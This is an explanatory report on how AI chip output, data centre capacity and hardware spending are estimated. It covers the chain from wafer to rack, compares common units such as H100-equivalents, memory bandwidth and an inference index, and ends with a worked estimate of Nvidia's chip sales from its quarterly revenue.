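# Measuring the AI hardware supply chain: chip output, data centre construction, and R&D and capital spending

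## The chain from silicon wafer to running data centre, and what can be counted along it

The AI hardware supply chain is the series of companies and factories that turn silicon, memory and electricity into the computing power that AI models run on. Its main product is the AI accelerator, or AI chip, a data centre processor built for the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Prominent examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. No company or government publishes a full count of these chips, so every worldwide figure is an estimate.

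By the last quarter of 2025, the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. AI data centres by then had a power capacity in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak electricity demand of New York State. Nvidia alone reported $107.6 billion of data centre revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier.

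### From design file to packaged chip

A Blackwell processor, the type that brought in most of Nvidia's AI chip revenue by mid-2025, begins as a set of files describing the physical layout of its circuits. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, and designers such as Nvidia and AMD employ tens of thousands of people, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Google and Amazon also design accelerators, mainly for their own data centres, but hand part of the engineering to specialist firms. Broadcom does the physical design of Google's TPU and places the manufacturing orders, while Marvell and Alchip support Amazon's Trainium, as Epoch AI notes in its work on chip components. These arrangements make chip output easier to measure, because even a TPU that Google keeps for itself shows up in Broadcom's revenue.

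The designer sends its files to a chip factory, or fab. For nearly every accelerator outside China, that fab belongs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and is usually in Taiwan. Huawei, which US export controls cut off from TSMC, relies on a separate chain for its Ascend chips. The fab builds up the circuits on a wafer, a disc of silicon typically 300 mm across, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. A saw then divides the wafer into dies, small rectangles of finished circuitry. Some dies are defective, and the yield is the percentage that work. Calculating the number of working dies from the number of wafers therefore requires the die size and the yield. TSMC's total output can't stand in for its AI chip output, because the company also makes chips for phones and other products. *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*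 (Morgan, 2026) attributes about two thirds of its revenue to these other chips.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the processor dies. It consists of stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it from idling. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it and ship it to TSMC. HBM is the most expensive component of an accelerator, and Epoch AI judges that it was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025.

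TSMC joins the dies and memory stacks on a common base using a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). The result is the package, which is what most people mean by "a chip". Confusing dies with packages can double a count. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that six million Blackwell GPUs had shipped outside China through October, but he was counting the two dies in each package separately. Epoch AI reads his statement as three million chips.

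### From server to running data centre

Most Blackwell chips go into a rack that links 72 of them, the NVL72. Companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Quanta appear to assemble most of the servers, though Nvidia sells some complete ones itself. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts sales through the end of 2025 at 1.9 million processors of the GB200 version and 1.5 million of the later GB300, enough to fill about 27,000 and 21,000 such racks. One GB200 rack has a specified peak of 720 quadrillion FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second, each a single addition or multiplication) in 4-bit arithmetic, or 10 quadrillion per processor. Real workloads reach only part of that peak.

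When Nvidia sells a chip, it records revenue. The buyer usually records capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on an asset that lasts several years, and charges it against profit gradually over that life. A company that pays $10 billion for accelerators and writes them off evenly over five years reports $10 billion of capex at once but a cost of $2 billion a year. Research and development (R&D) expense, such as chip designers' salaries, normally reduces profit in the year of the spending. When an AI company rents computing power, its rent is an expense, but the owner has already recorded the chips as capex, so adding the two counts the same hardware twice.

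The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Once chips are installed in a data centre, the natural measure is power, the rate at which they use energy. A leading accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so a gigawatt (a billion watts) is enough for about a million of them, before any allowance for cooling. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the combined draw of all the chips in its database at over 10 gigawatts. A data centre needs roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also draw power, which puts the total above 20 gigawatts. Few operators disclose how much capacity they actually run, but OpenAI has said that the data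 centres it rents had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses that figure to estimate the company's share of the world total.

Each stage leaves a different trace, and each trace has its own gap.

| Stage | What one can count | Record | Missing from the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Dollars of R&D | Designer's accounts | Spending on each chip model |
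| Fabrication | Wafers, then dies | TSMC's revenue by process generation | Customer and yield |
| Memory | HBM stacks, or gigabytes | Memory makers' earnings reports | The accelerator that each stack goes into |
| Packaging | CoWoS wafers per month | TSMC's remarks on capacity, analysts' supply-chain checks | Exact split between customers |
| Server assembly | Servers and racks | Assemblers' revenue, customs declarations | Often the chip model inside |
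| Sale | Dollars, rarely units | Designer's revenue, buyer's capex | Price and number of each model |
| Installation | Buildings and megawatts | Permits, satellite images | The chips behind the walls |
| Use | Megawatts or FLOP/s in operation | Occasional company disclosures | Most operators |

### Who estimates the totals

Accounting rules require listed companies to report revenue but not unit sales. Nvidia's data centre revenue combines sales of many chip models with sales of the cables and switches that connect them. Google does not disclose TPU volumes. Companies volunteer some figures, such as Huang's totals for Blackwell and the preceding Hopper generation, but only irregularly and in round numbers.

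Counting machines from public announcements also misses most capacity. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found no comprehensive dataset of such systems and built one of about 500, which they estimated captured 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Satellite images and permits give better coverage. The database behind Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI computing power, at 86 sites, in September 2026. Because more than half is still missing, estimates of the total start from sales.

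Epoch AI discloses more of its methods and data than anyone else in the field. Anyone can download and reuse its sales data, and it publishes the code for its Nvidia, AMD and TPU models, so readers can change an assumed price and rerun the calculation. However, it takes some of its chip prices from SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, and from analysts at the bank HSBC. If its count of Nvidia chips is close to a SemiAnalysis count, part of the agreement may come from the shared prices.

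SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model* covers more of the chain. It follows more than 85 products from 22 vendors each quarter, and compares how many units of each product the wafer starts, packaging bookings and memory plans would allow with how many shipped. Its analysts treat the difference as an early sign of a bottleneck. The firm outlines these steps but sells the workbook containing the numbers only to institutional customers. Bank research likewise goes to clients first and reaches everyone else through the press, often as a single price or volume without the reasoning behind it.

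Statistical agencies document their methods fully, but their trade and investment tables group accelerators with other computing equipment, so the tables can't be used to count chips. They are more useful for measuring spending. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of total growth.

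The commercial estimators have interests that could bias their figures. SemiAnalysis sells its model to hyperscalers, chip suppliers and investors, so its customers include companies whose output it estimates and people who trade their shares. Banks may seek business from the companies their analysts cover. Both might therefore lean towards optimism, though a client who loses money on an inflated forecast has a good reason not to renew. In at least one important case, the forecasts were too low. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough*, by the analyst firm Creative Strategies, reviews old forecasts of TSMC's packaging capacity. In January 2025 one model expected more than 80,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of that year, 2.7 to 3.2 times the 2023 estimate, which implies an earlier figure of 25,000 to 30,000. Epoch AI also has commercial ties. It sells custom research and advisory services,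 and it advertises that leaders at OpenAI and DeepMind trust its work.

### Which chips, at which stage, over what period

Two careful people can publish very different totals without either being wrong, if they have settled these three matters differently.

Counts of AI chips differ in which chips they include. Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei; its methodology now also includes Cambricon, a Chinese designer. SemiAnalysis adds the in-house chips of Meta, Microsoft and Tesla, among others. For unfamiliar processors, Pilz and colleagues checked for the low-precision number formats common in AI training, circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, fast memory, and evidence that someone had trained a notable model on the chip. Epoch AI leaves out gaming GPUs, though some AI practitioners use them. It also sets sales of the L40, a lower-grade Nvidia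 data centre chip, to zero for lack of information, so its model counts L40 revenue as H100 revenue and slightly overestimates the number of H100s.

"Spending on AI hardware" could refer to any of several stages of the chain, and the totals differ widely. Epoch AI estimates that the components of all Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators cost roughly $53 billion in 2025. Nvidia alone took in $111.0 billion from computing products in the nine months to October of that year. Total AI capex, which also includes buildings, power equipment and networks, was heading for $1 trillion a year in 2026.

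Chip counts also depend on the stage at which chips are counted. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* aims to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are running. On that basis, the world had computing power equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, but the equivalent of only about 16 million was running if installation takes three months. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* counts memory and wafers in the quarter when manufacturers used them, which is before the quarter when the finished chip was sold.

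A chip count can measure a flow or a stock. A flow is what companies sell in a given period. For example, Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. A stock is everything sold so far, or everything still in service. Epoch AI's stock count begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others, and it does not subtract chips that owners have retired. Omitting earlier sales and retirements causes fairly little error while sales are growing fast. The computing power sold has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, and at that rate the latest two years would make up 84% of everything ever sold. If growth slowed, retirements would begin to matter.

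Nvidia's financial quarters do not match calendar quarters. Its financial year ends in January, and its third quarter of fiscal 2027 ran from late July to 25 October 2026. Epoch AI converts such periods to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales. Of the 91 days in that quarter, 66 fell in July to September, so this method assigns about $78 billion of the $107.6 billion of data centre revenue to those months and the other $30 billion to October. When sales are rising, the method counts some of them too early.

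Epoch AI gives many of its estimates a 90% interval, a range that it believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Most of these intervals run from about two thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it. For Nvidia's A100 in the first quarter of 2022, Epoch AI estimates 147,645 chips, with an interval from 113,423 to 191,482. It leaves the figures unrounded only so that they add up more accurately. Epoch AI marks the entry as incomplete because Nvidia's fiscal quarter began on 31 January, so the estimate omits nearly all of that month. The interval accounts for uncertainty about factors such as the price of an A100, but not for the missing weeks.

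## Choosing a common unit for different chips

Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google TPUs rose by about 65%, while their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The average chip was about a fifth faster because Google had moved to more powerful models. A chip count doesn't reflect that change. Counts that combine different companies' chips are even more misleading, because one Nvidia GB300 processor has nearly four times the rated 8-bit speed of an Amazon Trainium2.

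### The H100-equivalent

The usual remedy is to convert every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI picked the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The formula is:

H100e = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵)

To convert a chip to H100 equivalents (H100e), we divide its peak dense speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. "Peak" means the speed with all the arithmetic circuits busy all the time, and "dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication. Google's TPU v7 has a peak of 4,614 trillion, which is 2.33 times the H100's, so a million TPU v7s equal 2.33 million H100e.

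"8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers that the chip multiplies. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they need less memory and smaller circuits, and most chips run about twice as fast each time the length halves. Developers train most models in a 16-bit format called BF16 and judge the accuracy of shorter formats against it, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary*. To make 4-bit numbers usable, engineers give each small group of them a shared scale factor, so the same 16 values can represent weights near 0.001 in one group and near 1 in another.

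Epoch AI chose 8-bit precision because it believes that AI companies now use it widely for inference, which means running a finished model, and that the major labs also train with it. It accepts either FP8, a floating-point format, or INT8, which holds whole numbers. Huawei's Ascend 910C has INT8 circuits but no FP8 ones, so it would have no score if only FP8 counted.

### One fleet in several units

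Here are rounded specifications for five chips. Speeds are in trillions of dense operations per second. The power figures for the three non-Nvidia chips are rough third-party estimates.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | 1,979 | none | 3.35 | 700 | 1.00 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 8.0 | 1,400 | 2.53 |
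| TPU v7 | 2,307 | 4,614 | none | 7.4 | 1,000 | 2.33 |
| Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | none | 2.9 | 500 | 0.66 |
| Ascend 910C | 752 | 1,504 | none | 3.2 | 800 | 0.76 |

One candidate unit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read from its high-bandwidth memory. Another is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit width, using whichever number format gives the highest product. US export rules use TPP, and the October 2023 version set the main limit at 4,800. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

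This example uses an imaginary fleet, with chip numbers chosen so that each type contributes about 100,000 H100e. All columns except chip count and power are in thousands of H100s.

| Chip | Number of chips | 8-bit speed | 16-bit speed | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 101 | 101 | 152 | 96 | 56 |
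| TPU v7 | 43,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 43 |
| Trainium2 | 150,000 | 98 | 101 | 101 | 130 | 75 |
| Ascend 910C | 130,000 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 124 | 104 |

Comparing chips by 16-bit speed instead of 8-bit speed leaves the ratios between them almost unchanged, because speed usually doubles when the bit width halves. Epoch AI makes this point in defence of its unit. The GB300 is the exception, because its 4-bit speed is three times its 8-bit speed. It therefore scores well ahead of everything else in the fleet in TPP, but exactly the same as the older GB200 in H100e. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut* reported that the GB300 delivered up to 1.4 times the GB200's throughput on one reasoning model in an early industry benchmark, a real improvement that the H100e doesn't capture.

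Measuring the fleet by memory bandwidth changes the ranking more, with the Trainium2s first and the TPUs last, because Amazon and Huawei pair slower processors with relatively fast memory. Trainium2 makes up 32% of this fleet by number of chips, 24% by bandwidth and 20% by 8-bit speed. The Ascends need more than twice as much power as the TPUs for the same number of H100e.

### Traps in data sheets

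Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives its 8-bit speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second "with sparsity", meaning that the chip can skip half of the multiplications if two in every four weights are zero. Few models have their zeros in that pattern, so the dense figure of 1,979 trillion is the one to use. Dividing another chip's sparse figure by the H100's dense figure would overstate how many H100s that chip is worth, and the mistake is easy to miss when the chip is unfamiliar. Halving the sparse figure doesn't always give the dense one. The GB300's 4-bit speed is 20,000 trillion operations per second with sparsity and 15,000 trillion without.

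Treating a count of dies as a count of chips also doubles the result. Huang's six million Blackwells are dies, two to a package, so multiplying them by the 2.5 H100e of a full package gives 15 million H100e, when the right answer is about 7.5 million. Nvidia's product names have been inconsistent too. In 2025 the company announced a rack of its next generation, Rubin, as the NVL144, counting dies, and it now sells the rack as the NVL72, counting packages. The Ascend 910C also contains two dies, so anyone using a count of Huawei chips has to find out whether the source counted dies or packages.

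The server around the chip causes a smaller discrepancy. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200, which usually goes into eight-chip servers, at 9,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second. The GB200, which has the same silicon in a liquid-cooled rack, is rated at 10,000 trillion. The B200 therefore counts as 2.27 H100e and the GB200 as 2.53, so a source that refers only to "Blackwell" leaves an uncertainty of about 11%.

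### Waiting for memory

All of these corrections still produce a peak speed, which many inference workloads can't reach. To write one token (a word or part of a word), a chip has to fetch from memory every weight that the model uses for that token. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives the example of a server with eight B200s, which can read 64 terabytes per second. GLM-5, a large Chinese model, needs about 21 gigabytes of weights per token in 4-bit form, so a single user can get at most about 3,000 tokens per second. Faster arithmetic would not raise that limit, though techniques such as having a small model guess several tokens ahead can.

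Operators get round this by serving many users together, so that the chips read the weights once for all of them. In its article on a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 GB200s serving Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, to users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. With 100 users at once, processing the input takes about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and 1 millisecond of data movement. Writing the output takes 30 milliseconds of arithmetic and 918 milliseconds of data movement. Each stage takes as long as the slower of the two, so the batch takes about 1,018 milliseconds. Doubling the arithmetic speed would save 5% of that time, and doubling the memory bandwidth would save 45%.

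With more users, arithmetic can replace memory as the limit. If the operator processes new inputs while the chips are waiting on memory for earlier outputs, this happens at around 870 users per rack, or at only 130 if each input is 25,000 tokens long. This partly justifies using the H100e as a common unit.

Memory bandwidth is an alternative unit, which Epoch AI uses as a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve models. In 2026 it put the total bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million terabytes per second, equal to that of about 21 million H100s. The total for 8-bit speed at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100e, so if the two totals refer to roughly the same date, the choice of unit hardly affects the size of the world's stock. It affects the growth rate more, since Epoch AI has total bandwidth growing by a factor of 4.1 a year and, in its crunch article, computing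 speed growing by a factor of 3.4.

But peak bandwidth is also a poor guide to real performance. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 real test runs, the chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and only 30% of their peak bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also includes the effect of time lost passing data between chips.

### The Inference Performance Index

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced a newer measure, Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, partly to account for the time spent passing data between chips. The index also accounts for memory and arithmetic. It models how much of a fixed workload each type of chip could serve and expresses the result in GB300-equivalents. The workloads are agentic, meaning that an AI model works in many steps, calls software tools and rereads a long record of what it has done. On such work a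 GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, according to the summary in Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026).

The GB300 has 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed and 2.4 times its bandwidth, so neither comes close to accounting for that gain. Part of the explanation is the GB300's 4-bit speed, which is 7.6 times the H100's 8-bit speed. The links between chips also matter. Li's index rates a GB300 in a 72-chip rack at about 1.9 times a B300 in an eight-chip server, although the two have the same silicon.

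Differences in memory size could account for much of the rest. In 4-bit form, the weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 17.5 gigabytes per chip for the records of users' sessions. A GB300 rack has 72 chips with 288 gigabytes each and needs only one copy of the weights, which leaves about 281 gigabytes per chip, or 16 times as much. Agentic sessions are long and produce large records, which SemiAnalysis describes as straining the capacity of high-bandwidth memory and pushing operators to move records into slower storage. A chip with little spare memory can serve few sessions at once, so it loses the benefit of batching.

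In the imaginary fleet, the 100,000 H100s and the 40,000 GB300s each amount to about 100,000 H100e. On Li's index, the GB300s have ten times the capacity of the H100s.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to Epoch AI's sales data and finds that the world's agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, doubling about every five and a half months. Computing power measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold, doubling in just under nine months. Both figures come from the same year of chip sales, and they differ because large racks replaced small servers. The gap might close once most of the stock is in racks, but the next generation may reopen it. Nvidia advertises up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt for its Rubin rack, on one model and at a high speed per user.

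The 4.6 figure is modelled and depends on the workload. If people had mostly sent short questions to small models, growth from the same chips would have been lower. Epoch AI's crunch article, which modelled arithmetic and memory bandwidth but not the links between chips, put the growth of inference capacity at 3.4 times a year.

### Measured speeds

Benchmarks time real chips, so they can be used to check the modelling. InferenceX, an open-source project by SemiAnalysis, runs open models on hardware from Nvidia, AMD, Google and others, and publishes the scripts and logs. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, the project's AgentX test reproduces the structure of recorded coding sessions, including the pauses between turns and the subagents that a session starts. The test records tokens per second per chip, per user and per megawatt.

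Nobody has turned benchmark results into a unit for counting the world's chips, because the gap between two chips can change with the test conditions, even on a single model. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* compared chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro in the summer of 2026. When each user received 75 tokens per second, a B200 produced 255 tokens per second in total and a B300 produced 247. At 100 tokens per second for each user, the B200 produced 117 and the B300 produced 193, or 64% more. AMD's MI355X produced 91 and 57 at the same two settings, although on paper it has slightly more 8-bit speed than the B200. Much of its deficit may be due to software, which can improve after the chip is sold.

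Token output can vary more on one machine than between different machines. Nexithon Technologies cites a test in which a Rubin system produced 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 requests running (32 per user) and 804 with five (161 per user). Storage also affects output. In a trial by the companies WEKA and Nebius, the same eight B300s produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour once they could keep session records on shared flash drives instead of recomputing them.

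The measurements support Li's central claim that racks beat older servers by far more than peak speed implies. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, that measures how many coding agents a system can serve at once without falling below set speeds. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that in the first round a GB300 supported 57.5 agents and an H200 supported 1.4. The GB300 therefore supported 41 times as many agents, even though the H200 has more memory than the H100 in Li's comparison. Per megawatt, it supported about 24 times as many.

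Nvidia's AgentX figures, also per megawatt, show how much the factor depends on the model. The GB300's advantage over the H200 is up to 15 times for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and up to 80 times for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. Vendors pick flattering cases, but memory size is again a plausible reason for the difference. At 4 bits per weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up 800 gigabytes and would fit in the 1,128 gigabytes of memory on an eight-chip H200 server, but Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes and would not.

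### Matching the unit to the question

The H100e is the better unit for training and for tracking the growth of computing power over several years. Training handles many tokens in parallel, much as input processing does, so arithmetic is more often the limit. The unit also stays fixed, so an H100 sold in 2023 still counts as one H100e in 2026. An H100's inference score falls as models get larger and rises as serving software improves, so a long series based on that score would mix changes in the hardware with changes in what people run on it.

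The H100e understates recent growth in the number of AI agents the world could run. Li's index is the best available guide to that number, preferably alongside a measured result for a similar workload. For a buyer choosing between two systems, a test at the speed its users need is more useful than a general unit. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a benchmark from the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London, does not name a best chip because the cheapest and the fastest are rarely the same.

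Megawatts suit questions about the grid and connect chip sales to data centre construction. Converting them to H100e requires a date, because the ratio depends on which chips are in use. Counting only the chips' own power, a megawatt of H100s is about 1,430 H100e, and a megawatt of GB300s is about 1,800.

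## Estimating Nvidia and AMD chip sales from revenue

Nvidia publishes its data centre revenue every quarter but has only occasionally said how many chips it sold. Epoch AI therefore works backwards from the money. It isolates the revenue from AI chips, splits that between chip models, and divides each part by the model's average selling price. For each model:

number of chips = data centre revenue × computing share × hardware share × model's share ÷ average selling price

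The computing share leaves out networking equipment, and the hardware share leaves out software and cloud services. The last step converts the result from Nvidia's fiscal quarters to calendar quarters. Nvidia reports only the first term every quarter, so the estimator has to find or guess the others.

### Removing networking, software and cloud

Until spring 2026 the computing share was easy to find, because Nvidia reported computing and networking revenue separately.

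| Period (approximate) | Data centre revenue | Computing revenue | Computing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2022 – Jan 2023 | $15.0B | $11.3B | 75% |
| Feb 2023 – Jan 2024 | $47.5B | $38.9B | 82% |
| Feb 2024 – Jan 2025 | $115.3B | $102.3B | 89% |
| Feb – Oct 2025 | $131.4B | $111.0B | 84% |
| Feb – Apr 2026 | $75.2B | $60.4B | 80% |

In May 2026 Nvidia announced that it would divide data centre revenue by type of customer instead of into compute and networking. One category is for public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and the other is for everyone else. The May release still gave the old split for the quarter to April, but the August release dropped it, so anyone working from the releases now has to assume what share of revenue comes from networking.

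That share rose from 16% in the quarter to October 2025 to 20% in the quarter to April 2026. In Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, attributes the growth in networking to the links inside GB200 and GB300 systems. A model that still used the 11% share from two years earlier would have overestimated the number of chips sold in the April quarter by about 11%.

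Computing revenue also includes some software and cloud services, which made up about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion total in 2024. Epoch AI assumes hardware makes up 95–99% of computing revenue. Nvidia's cloud business mostly runs on chips that Nvidia has sold and then rented back, so treating cloud revenue as chip sales would count some chips twice.

Sales of processors other than GPUs are a newer complication. In its August release, Nvidia announced that the Groq 3 LPX, a separate inference accelerator, was in full production, and that SpaceXAI would deploy Nvidia's Vera CPUs, which are general-purpose processors. Nvidia counts CPUs as computing hardware. For every $1 billion of these sales that a modeller mistakes for GB300 revenue, the estimate will be about 23,000 GPUs too high.

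### Splitting the revenue between models

Nvidia does not regularly break down sales by chip, so Epoch AI relies on what executives tell investors. They sometimes give figures, such as that Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, about a third of the total, and nearly 70% of computing revenue in the next quarter. At other times they only indicate which chip leads. In November 2025, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, called Blackwell Ultra, the version in the GB300, "our leading architecture across all customer categories". In its notes, Epoch AI puts Blackwell Ultra at two thirds of Blackwell revenue that quarter.

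Epoch AI estimates from these remarks that the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) made up about 80% of revenue in 2023 and 2024 and 15–20% in the first half of 2025. Chips made for China were most of the rest in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia described the move to Blackwell as "nearly complete" in spring 2025, but Hopper sales rose again in the following quarter, which an estimate that assumed a steady decline would have missed.

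Some chips share an entry because Nvidia never reported their sales separately. Epoch AI counts the H200 with the H100, and the B100, a weaker Blackwell that probably sold little, with the B200. The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The extra memory costs Nvidia about $1,000, which would add about $4,000 to the price if Nvidia kept its usual margin of 75%. Combining the H200 with the H100 hardly affects a total in H100e, since that unit doesn't account for memory. It matters more for estimates of inference capacity, especially since at least one analyst expected the H200 to make up most Hopper sales from mid-2024.

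The count starts in 2022, so it misses the computing power of earlier chips. An older Epoch AI series suggests that chips in place at the end of 2021 had about 8% of the total computing power at the end of 2024, though some of them had probably gone out of service by then.

### What one chip brings in

List prices are a poor guide to what the biggest customers pay, because they buy in bulk. Nvidia launched an eight-chip A100 server in 2020 at $199,000, or about $25,000 per chip. In 2023, CNBC reported a price of around $10,000 for the chip alone. Epoch AI uses $10,000 to $15,000 per chip, so dividing revenue by the list price would have given about half as many chips. The gap was smaller for the H100. Public listings for H100 servers came to about $35,000 per chip, while SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that hyperscalers paid $190,000 for an eight-chip server, or just under $24,000 per chip.

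When Nvidia sells a complete server, it earns revenue on other parts as well as the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that the eight H100s in one of Nvidia's servers cost $195,000 and the whole server about $270,000, so other parts made up 28% of the price. If Nvidia had sold every H100 this way, dividing its revenue by the price of a bare chip would have overstated the number sold by 38%.

The true error is probably much smaller. According to a 2023 article cited by Epoch AI, complete servers made up about 20% of Nvidia's data centre revenue, with other companies assembling or selling the rest. The other parts would then account for 20% × 28%, or roughly 6%, of revenue, and some of that belongs under networking. Epoch AI allows for this by setting its price ranges somewhat higher and wider than the reported chip prices, rather than by making a separate deduction.

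The best evidence for Blackwell chip prices is the price of a full rack. SemiAnalysis put a GB200 rack at $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 for each of its 72 processors, and HSBC put it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 each. Part of that money counts as networking revenue. Networking made up 18% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in one quarter of 2025, which Epoch AI treats as a rough upper limit for the networking share of a rack's price. Subtracting the full 18% from SemiAnalysis' figures leaves $36,000–40,000 per processor. Epoch AI estimates $35,000–40,000 from the evidence, then widens the range to $33,000–42,000, which it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

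The GB300 has more memory than the GB200 and costs more. HSBC puts the price of a GB300 rack at $3 million, 15% above its GB200 figure, and Apple reportedly paid $3.7–4 million per rack. Epoch AI estimates the GB300's price by adding 10–20% to its GB200 range.

| Chip | Period | Price range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $30,700 |
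| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,200 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 |
| GB200 | from late 2024 | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 |
| GB300 | from mid-2025 | $38,000–49,000 | $43,200 |

The middle value is the geometric mean of the low and high prices, which is the square root of their product. It suits a price that could be too high or too low by the same factor.

At these prices, a mistake in the product mix can bias estimates of chip count and computing power in opposite directions. A billion dollars buys about 39,000 H100s at the 2025 price, or 23,000 GB300s, which provide 59,000 H100e of computing power. If a modeller mistakes a billion dollars of GB300 revenue for H100 revenue, the estimated chip count will be too high and the estimated computing power too low.

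### The quarter to October 2026

We can now apply the formula to the $107.6 billion that Nvidia reported for its latest quarter. The best clue to the product mix is in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026), which gives the first sales of Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Nvidia disclosed neither a shipment count nor an average system price for Vera Rubin (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

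| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre revenue | Reported | $107.6B |
| Remove networking | 22% | $83.9B |
| Remove software and cloud | 3% | $81.4B |
| Vera Rubin's part | $20B, less the same deductions | $15.1B |
| Blackwell's part | Everything else | $66.3B |
| Rubin processors | $60,000 each | 0.25 million |
| Blackwell processors | $43,000 each | 1.54 million |
| Total | | 1.79 million |

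The networking share of 22% is between April's 20% and the roughly 23% it would have reached had it kept rising at its recent pace. The calculation assumes that the $20 billion is the price of whole racks, including networking, and that all the Blackwells are GB300s. The Rubin price is a guess. On these assumptions, the Blackwells alone amount to 3.9 million H100e.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the GB300 price. A price of $38,000 gives an estimate of 1.74 million Blackwells, while $49,000 gives 1.35 million. Changing the networking share by two percentage points changes the total by less than 3%. A Rubin price of $80,000 would lower the total by about 60,000 processors. If the $20 billion were computing revenue alone, the estimate would include about 80,000 more Rubins and 110,000 fewer Blackwells, which would barely change the total.

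The GB300 price is also out of date, because the evidence for it comes mostly from 2025. Memory has since become more expensive, and Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from about 75% to 71–72% in the next quarter, which suggests costs are rising faster than prices. But Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the financial year that begins in early 2027. If prices go up, a modeller who uses the old ones will overestimate the number of chips sold.

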